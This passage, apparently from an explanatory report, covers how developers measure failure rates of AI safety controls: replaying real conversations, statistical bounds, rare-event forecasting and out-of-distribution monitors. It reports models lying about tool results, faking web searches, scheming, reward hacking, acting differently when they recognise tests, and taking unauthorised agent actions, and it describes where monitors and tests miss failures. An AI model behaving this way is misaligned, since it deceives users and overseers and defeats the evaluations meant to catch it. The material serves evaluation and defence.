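At p = 0.1% and b = 5%, the chance of success per account is about 2%, compared with 63% for 1,000 unrestricted attempts. But each account still allows about 20 attempts on average, so someone with 35 accounts has a 50% chance of success after roughly 690 attempts, the same number as without closures. Closing accounts therefore forces an attacker to get more accounts but doesn't change the number of attempts needed, and it works best when new accounts are hard to get. The company also learns of the attack, which may give it time to fix the weakness.

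The same arithmetic applies to honest users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless messages, and these errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Closing accounts automatically after one flag would punish the most active users. At OpenAI, a small team of human reviewers examines conversations that suggest a plan to harm others and can ban accounts. Reviewers can consider the wider context, but they usually act after the model has answered.

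Adding another control can reduce the failure rate itself. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes safety measures at every stage from a model's first training to monitoring after release. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different prompts:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The next table uses two controls that each miss 1% of attacks.

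| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | Both fail | Attempts for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 6,931 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 100% | 1% | 69 |

A developer who tests the two controls separately would measure a 1% failure rate for each in every row. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 0.01%, which could be wrong by a factor of up to 100. The only way to find the actual rate is to test the controls together and record which prompts get past both.

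There is good reason to expect different controls to fail on some of the same prompts. If disguised harmful requests have activations close to those of harmless ones, as Goyal and Daumé found, a steering gate and a probe that both read activations may fail together. A guard model reads text instead, but it could miss the same prompts as the probe if both were trained on the same examples. Long conversations may also weaken several layers at once. OpenAI reported both degraded safety training and classifiers that underestimated severity, but not how often both happened together.

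Layers of controls are therefore more likely to fail independently if they use different information. Checking the answer can catch harm that checking the prompt missed, and reviewing the whole account can connect conversations that look harmless separately. But in a long personal conversation, adding more filters for dangerous instructions may achieve little, because the failure is often a sympathetic reply that no filter was built to catch.

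### Systematic failures in mostly harmless traffic

There is fairly strong evidence that failures are systematic rather than random, because the topic of a conversation helps predict them. Emotional and personal topics appear to be weak areas in simulated conversations, replayed histories and real traffic. Length also has an effect in the replayed histories. Language matters too, although its effect differs between models.

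They are also rare in ordinary traffic. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations. Much of the evidence for high failure rates comes from deliberately difficult tests, and OpenAI says the error rates in its tests do not represent average traffic. Controls can fail often in emotional conversations and still have a low average failure rate if most people are asking about code.

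A low rate per conversation can still mean a high risk for some people. Someone who has 30 conversations about relationships, each with an 8% chance of moderate or severe distortion potential, would have a 92% chance of at least one such conversation if the conversations were independent. But the risk probably varies a lot between people, so many would have none and a few would have several. Those few probably include the most vulnerable users, since Sharma and colleagues found that distortion was more common when users showed signs of distress or dependence on the chatbot.

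Even if controls fail only on rare prompts, attackers can choose those prompts. For ordinary users, the average failure rate mostly reflects the most common uses. If a chatbot gained a million programmers and its controls rarely failed on programming prompts, its average failure rate would fall, but people asking about their marriages would face the same risk as before.

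## Replaying real conversations before release

To estimate how often a control will fail in ordinary use, developers need prompts in realistic proportions, which difficult tests don't provide. One way to get them is to reuse past conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which runs recent conversations through an unreleased model and uses its answers to forecast failure rates. The company can check these forecasts after release.

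### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and discarded everything that came after each message. For example, if they drew the seventh message that someone sent to GPT-5.2, the candidate model, GPT-5.4, would receive the first six messages, GPT-5.2's replies to them and the seventh message, and then write its own answer.

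An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers aren't yet tracking. For each kind they already track, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions) labels every answer, and the share it flags is the forecast rate. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

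The candidate writes only one answer per conversation, and the user never reacts to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Long conversations still carry a lot of weight, because a conversation with fifty user messages has fifty chances to be sampled.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise and everything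 sent through the API, which other companies use to build products, so the sample would not include conversations with a pharmacy's chatbot.

### Successes and failures

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts from real traffic that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content over three changes from one model to the next, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Across all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

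Extremism explains part of this gap. Every model scored zero on the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict any change. This accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses on large changes. Without extremism, replay would score 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7. But the hard prompts also sometimes predicted a change in the wrong direction. On them, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 did (4.1% compared with 1.8%). In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1, as replay had predicted.

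Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a real rate of about 6.7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would probably also correlate well with the new model's, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others.

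The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the fairest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates, whereas they made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 before the release and revised it afterwards, when they had made the simulation more realistic. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
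|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. The preregistered test gave p = 0.66, and the conventional threshold for evidence in favour of replay is below 0.05. Replay came closer to the real rate than this assumption did for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

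Replay therefore seems most useful when a rate is about to change a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will, so a more practical measure is how often its forecasts of large changes come true. In the published figures, replay forecast that the rates of eight of GPT-5.4's behaviours would change by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of them moved in the forecast direction. For the other three, harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking, replay forecast a fall and the rate rose. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to expect 12 correct predictions out of 13 in practice.

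The forecast error was largest for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was getting worse. The same behaviour also provides the best evidence for the audit. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have discovered it before that release. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this evidence comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

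The forecasting error on emotional dependence may matter more for safety. Replay predicted a slight fall in the rate, but it rose to two and a half times its earlier level. Dependence might develop over many exchanges with the same model, which a single new answer can't reproduce, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. If r(A→B) is the failure rate when model A answers in conversations taken from model B, the error splits into two factors:

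forecast / actual = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / actual]

Both r(5.4→5.2) and r(5.4→5.4) use the same model and test environment, so their ratio shows the effect of changed conversations. The ratio of r(5.4→5.4) to the actual rate shows the effect of an unrealistic environment, because both rates come from GPT-5.4's own conversations. Suppose the forecast, r(5.4→5.2), is 5 per 100,000, replaying the new conversations gives an r(5.4→5.4) of 10, and the real rate is 40. Changed conversations then account for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 4. The two effects can also cancel out. If the forecast is 20, the replay gives 10 and the real rate is 20, the forecast is correct despite both problems.

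The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the biggest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the production system, and they have since corrected this.

Tool use is a more lasting problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read and change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. A judge then tried to tell the replayed work from the original. At first, it mistook the replay for the original 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original conversation,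 a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The error split is encouraging about ordinary distribution shift. Users and topics had time to change between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's, and the earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model. Yet these changes moved none of the 20 rates by more than a factor of about 2.5. Seegmiller and Preum found that users' prompts differ considerably from one period to another, but such differences evidently need not change overall failure rates to the same degree.

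A factor of 2.5 is still large for a company that has planned around a particular failure rate. The result also comes from just two releases of the same product, a few months apart. A sharp rise among a small group of users might barely show in these averages.

Failure rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical behaviour, they changed more during that time than from one model to the next, but the behaviours that varied most changed more between models. OpenAI was updating system prompts and other settings during the same period, so users may not account for all of the shifts. Still, Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

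Replaying old conversations provides little evidence about new uses. If a chatbot gains the ability to make purchases, its old conversations contain no purchases to replay. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness when a model's abilities suddenly expand.

Replay is also a weak test of adaptive attacks. The old conversations contain attacks on the old model, and the replay stops after one answer, before an attacker could adjust to the new model. OpenAI recommends replay as a supplement to red teaming. The company puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures require other tests or statistical bounds.

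### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. For example, if a model follows instructions more carefully when it recognises a test, a system prompt could look more effective than it is.

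Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any mention of how it might be graded or monitored.

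| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
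| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. GPT-5.2 correctly identified every traditional test the researchers tried as a test 99% to 100% of the time, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misidentified as tests often involved school assignments or people trying out the model's abilities.

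These figures are strong evidence that replay works better than artificial tests, but they don't show that it works better than hard prompts taken from real traffic. OpenAI already uses such prompts and says they don't have this problem.

The close match between replayed and real conversations may not last as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, again with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from a mixture of models, so the comparison isn't exact. When a judge had to pick the original from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but distinguishable. However, OpenAI found almost identical rates of reasoning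 about grading or monitoring in replayed and real traffic.

Later models may recognise more often that a replay is a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A developer should therefore measure evaluation awareness again for each new model, rather than assume that using real messages keeps the model from noticing the replay.

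### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

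That result is useful for such old data, and it suggests that auditors could get a rough estimate without a company's logs. But WildChat's conversations were with OpenAI's models, so they may predict failures less well for other companies' products. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

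The errors were much larger where chatbot use has changed most. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so the collection is a poor source for testing controls in long, emotional conversations.

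### Replaying with a control on and off

Sheahan and Carroll measured both the WildChat rates and the real ones with OpenAI's usual safeguards running, so their figures describe the whole system and not the effect of any one control. A developer could measure that effect by replaying every conversation twice, with the control on and with it off, and changing nothing else. Williams and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their method suits it well. Both runs would use the same conversations, so a different mix of prompts could not explain a difference in the results.

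In each pair of answers, the control may prevent a failure, cause one or make no difference. If it prevents b failures and causes c among n conversations, the failure rate changes by

(c − b) / n

and, when failures are rare, the standard error of this change is about √(b + c) / n. Conversations where both answers fail, or neither does, drop out of both formulas.

The developer should also separate the results by kind of conversation, as the invented example below shows. In it, a developer tests a steering vector on 200,000 replayed conversations.

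| Kind of conversation | Number | Failures with control off | Prevented | Caused | Failures with control on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 190,000 | 160 | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| Long and practical | 8,000 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Long and emotional | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All | 200,000 | 220 | 150 | 60 | **130** |

The control reduces failures by 41% overall but doubles them in long emotional conversations. That group has 20 more failures, about three times the standard error of 6.3 (√40), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 200 such conversations and a tenth of the failures, the increase would be 2 with a standard error of 2, and the developer could not tell whether the increase was due to chance. It would therefore make sense to replay extra conversations from small but risky groups, then weight each group's failure rate by its real share of traffic to estimate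 the overall rate.

Because sampled answers vary, some pairs would differ even if the control did nothing. This random variation should cause about as many failures as it prevents, so it mostly cancels in c − b. But it can make the control seem to change more individual answers than it does. Replaying a sample of conversations twice with the control off would show how much variation to expect.

The closest published example of a paired replay compares two models rather than the same model with a control on and off. In the 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if no task was flagged for both models, which would make the standard error largest, the difference of 39 is nearly four times that error (√107, or about 10). But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, which the totals alone would not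 show.

The same system card also tests agents with and without an inference-time control, a set of instructions telling the agent when to ask the user for approval. The tasks were constructed to be difficult. With the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its rate of data leaks fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. Sol's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's started much lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Replaying real tasks would show how much these differences matter in ordinary work.

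A paired replay doesn't always need access to the model's internals. A pharmacy that rents a model could replay its own customers' conversations under two versions of its system prompt, if its privacy rules allow this. The pharmacy should also grade the answers for over-refusal.

Old conversations also reflect the controls that were on at the time. If the chatbot had a system prompt, its earlier replies already follow that prompt, and the model may imitate them even after the developer removes the prompt. The replay would then understate the prompt's effect. If a filter ended dangerous conversations early, the logs contain few examples of what would have happened next. Neither problem affects a conversation's first message, because there are no earlier replies. For later messages, a developer would need to let the conversation develop separately with the control on and off, using simulated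 users or a small trial with real ones.

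## Measuring coverage and bounding rare failures

Even a replay of real conversations uses a limited sample, which leaves out some kinds of prompt and contains too few of others to reveal rare failures. Statistical methods can estimate how much traffic the sample has missed, and how high the failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. For failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size, researchers have begun to extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing one.

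### How much traffic a test leaves out

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's traffic, tests a control on them and sorts them into kinds, such as long Spanish conversations about medicines. If 400 kinds appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the share of traffic that belongs to kinds missing from the sample is

f₁ / n = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of prompts. To see why this works, take one prompt out of the sample and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. For 400 of the 10,000 prompts it doesn't, so the next prompt to arrive should have about a 4% chance of being a new kind.

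The estimate comes with a guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes to McAllester and Ortiz. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √[ln(4/γ) / n]

For 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 5 percentage points, so the missing share could be as high as 9%. The bound holds for any mix of prompts, and the error is usually much smaller.

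Missing even a small share of prompts can matter, because rare kinds of prompt can cause a large part of the failures, as the long emotional chats did in the first section's example.

The estimate depends on how the developer groups the prompts. If the only kinds are "English" and "other", the sample will include both. If every distinct wording is its own kind, almost every kind appears once and the estimate approaches 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrated this with data from wearable motion sensors. Grouping the data by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's angle gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each step increased the share of data in kinds with few examples. With an even finer grouping, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

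Pal and colleagues found about the same share in 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis, and they take this as evidence that the method applies generally. But a small sample sorted into many groups will almost always look sparse, so the 95% may mostly reflect their choice of groups. For a safety control, a useful grouping separates prompts on which the control is likely to fail at different rates, so it needs to account for at least conversation length, language and topic.

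### What a clean test proves

If a control fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A test of 100,000 prompts with no failures therefore gives an upper bound of 0.003%, or 3,000 failures in 100 million messages. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that it is.

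Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a test would find no failures in a system that fails at a given rate. In the table, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of eight tests Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
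| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A control that has no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Such a result is also less informative at low rates when a developer wants to know whether a control has halved the failure rate. It lowers the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by only 23%.

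These calculations assume independent prompts, but many tests contain variants of the same few templates. If each template has m variants and their results have a correlation of ρ, Kaur notes that the test is worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent prompts. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 10,000 prompts is worth about 2,900.

The developer also has to set the number of prompts before testing starts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the exact bound to false alarms from an AI-text detector, warns that stopping a test based on its results requires a different procedure.

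Errors in grading change the bound too. If the grader misses half of all failures, a test that finds none only supports a bound of 6/n. Graders can also flag answers that aren't failures. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a language model's estimate of the share of risky conversations in a set of 568 was about 13 percentage points higher than that of human experts. When real failures are rare, false flags can easily outnumber them, so people need to read the flagged answers as well as a sample of the unflagged ones.

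### Matching a test to real traffic

A test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, scoring similarity by the words they contain. The average score was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

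If a test contains the same kinds of prompt as the traffic but in different proportions, the developer can correct for this by giving each prompt x the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is the share of that kind in the traffic and p(x) is its share in the test. The estimated failure rate is then Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, where y_i is 1 if prompt i caused a failure and 0 if it didn't.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size shows roughly how many equally weighted prompts would give the same precision:

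n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Suppose a test has 990 short conversations and 10 long ones, but long conversations now make up 15% of traffic. Reweighting the test to match traffic gives each long conversation a weight of 15 and each short one a weight of 0.86, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 336. A single failure among the ten long conversations would add 1.5 percentage points to the estimated overall failure rate. In practice, the reduction in sample size is often modest. Across 120 reweighted comparisons of language models in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the effective sample was typically 90% of the original, though it fell to 14% in the worst case.

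Reweighting can't make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. Its p(x) is zero, so its weight is undefined, and there is no result to weight. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which predicts a model's score on one benchmark from prompts in another, therefore assumes that the original benchmark covers everything in the new one. The effective sample size doesn't show when this assumption fails. If a developer tests only 1,000 short conversations, every weight is the same and the effective sample size is 1,000, no matter how many long conversations the traffic contains.

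The method also assumes that the failure rate within each kind of conversation stays the same. If long conversations have become more emotional since the test, increasing their weight will not account for the change.

Choosing the right sample sizes before the test works better than correcting them afterwards. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into kinds and decides how many prompts to draw from each. If every prompt costs the same to test, the most precise estimate of the overall rate comes from making the number of prompts of kind k proportional to

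q_k √[r_k(1 − r_k)]

where r_k is the failure rate for that kind. For the invented chatbot in the first section, a random sample of 1,000 conversations at launch would contain about 950 short ones, 40 long ones and 10 that are long and emotional. The formula gives 777, 145 and 78 instead, and the resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 1,800 random conversations.

The formula requires the failure rates that the test is meant to measure, but a developer can start with rough guesses from a small pilot. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares sampling methods for language models that write code, including one that adapts its sampling during the test.

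### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some failures would be serious even at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range in which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible. To forecast them, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information from each test prompt than whether one answer was harmful. A prompt that the model refuses a hundred times may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

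ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share S of prompts that score above a high value ψ follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to estimate how high the scores will go among many more prompts.

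The line means that −log p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts and forecasts the last two rows.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

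A few attempts with any of the tested prompts would be unlikely to produce a harmful answer, but one of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce one about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts per substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

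That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a failure that a clean test would miss, but not to certify a precise rate. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

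The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution shifts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts can be much worse when it does. In one experiment, users tried to extract a password from a model whose system prompt told it to keep the password secret. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the forecast used only the mildest type of attack and the later prompts came from the other types.

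Forecasts can fail without any shift, because a small test may miss a rare and risky kind of prompt. In the password experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. Something similar may happen with real prompts. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

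One proposal is to fine-tune the model so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it needs far more prompts than the later forecasts do.

### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and sampling thousands of answers to each would be expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by using a steering vector to make the model less safe. They sample answers from the steered model and weight each harmful one by

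probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

This applies the correction used for test prompts to answers. If the steered model gives a harmful answer half the time and the original gives one in 10,000 attempts, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/5,000 on average. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to recognise harmful answers.

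Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss many failures. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 plain harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, and some raised the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for Llama rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A developer who groups prompts only by topic and language would put both wordings in the same group.

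Angell and colleagues could reliably predict the highest risks among 70% of the paraphrases from the other 30%. This is easier than forecasting for new traffic because they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both parts.

Other methods don't need a less safe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but regularly shift more of the sampling to partial answers whose activations suggest that harm is likely to follow. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Because the search may miss some, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of an answer that their classifier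 counts as harmful. A developer can use this bound to prove that a prompt is risky, but not that it is safe.

### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

Since no test covers everything, a developer may also want an out-of-distribution detector, which checks after release whether a conversation looks different from the training data. A guard model, by contrast, checks whether a conversation looks unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the two together on a benchmark called MOOD.

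Commercial guard models are trained on so many examples that it is hard to know what is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, excluding seven types of failure. This is stricter than leave-one-dataset-out testing, where the missing dataset may contain types of harm that also appear in the training data.

They combined the guard model with two detectors. One measures perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the guard model's activations are from their usual range on safe conversations, a quantity called the Mahalanobis distance. The software adds the detectors' output to the guard model's score:

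S = S_guard + λ S_detector

The researchers chose λ without using any of the unfamiliar failures, and set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations caused a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of failures that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B detected.

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar harm** | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
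| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The published averages are 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, but they include the familiar harm. For the seven unfamiliar types alone, they fall to 31.3% and 39.2%. The detectors helped with most failures that the guard model already partly recognised, but hardly at all with dishonesty about tools or insecure code. One reason is that perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a short lie about a tool barely changes it.

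Training on more varied data did not reliably fix the problem either. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven missing types and tested them on the seventh. The variety clearly helped with some types, such as scheming, but on most types these models did about as well as a combination of guard models each trained on only one extra type.

Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, and the detectors can flag them too. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none on its own but 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector added. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data lowered the share flagged to 7.6% without reducing detection of the other failures. But the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it is unclear whether the adjusted detector would still catch them.

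A detector like this may therefore be more useful for finding gaps in a test than for blocking answers. If it flags almost every Swahili conversation, the developer knows to add Swahili prompts, including harmful ones, to the test before adjusting the detector to treat the language as familiar.

### A coverage table for one control

Suppose the pharmacy from the first section wants to know how often its chatbot breaks the system prompt's rules on doses and crisis lines. It sorts its traffic into non-overlapping categories and tests a random sample from each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

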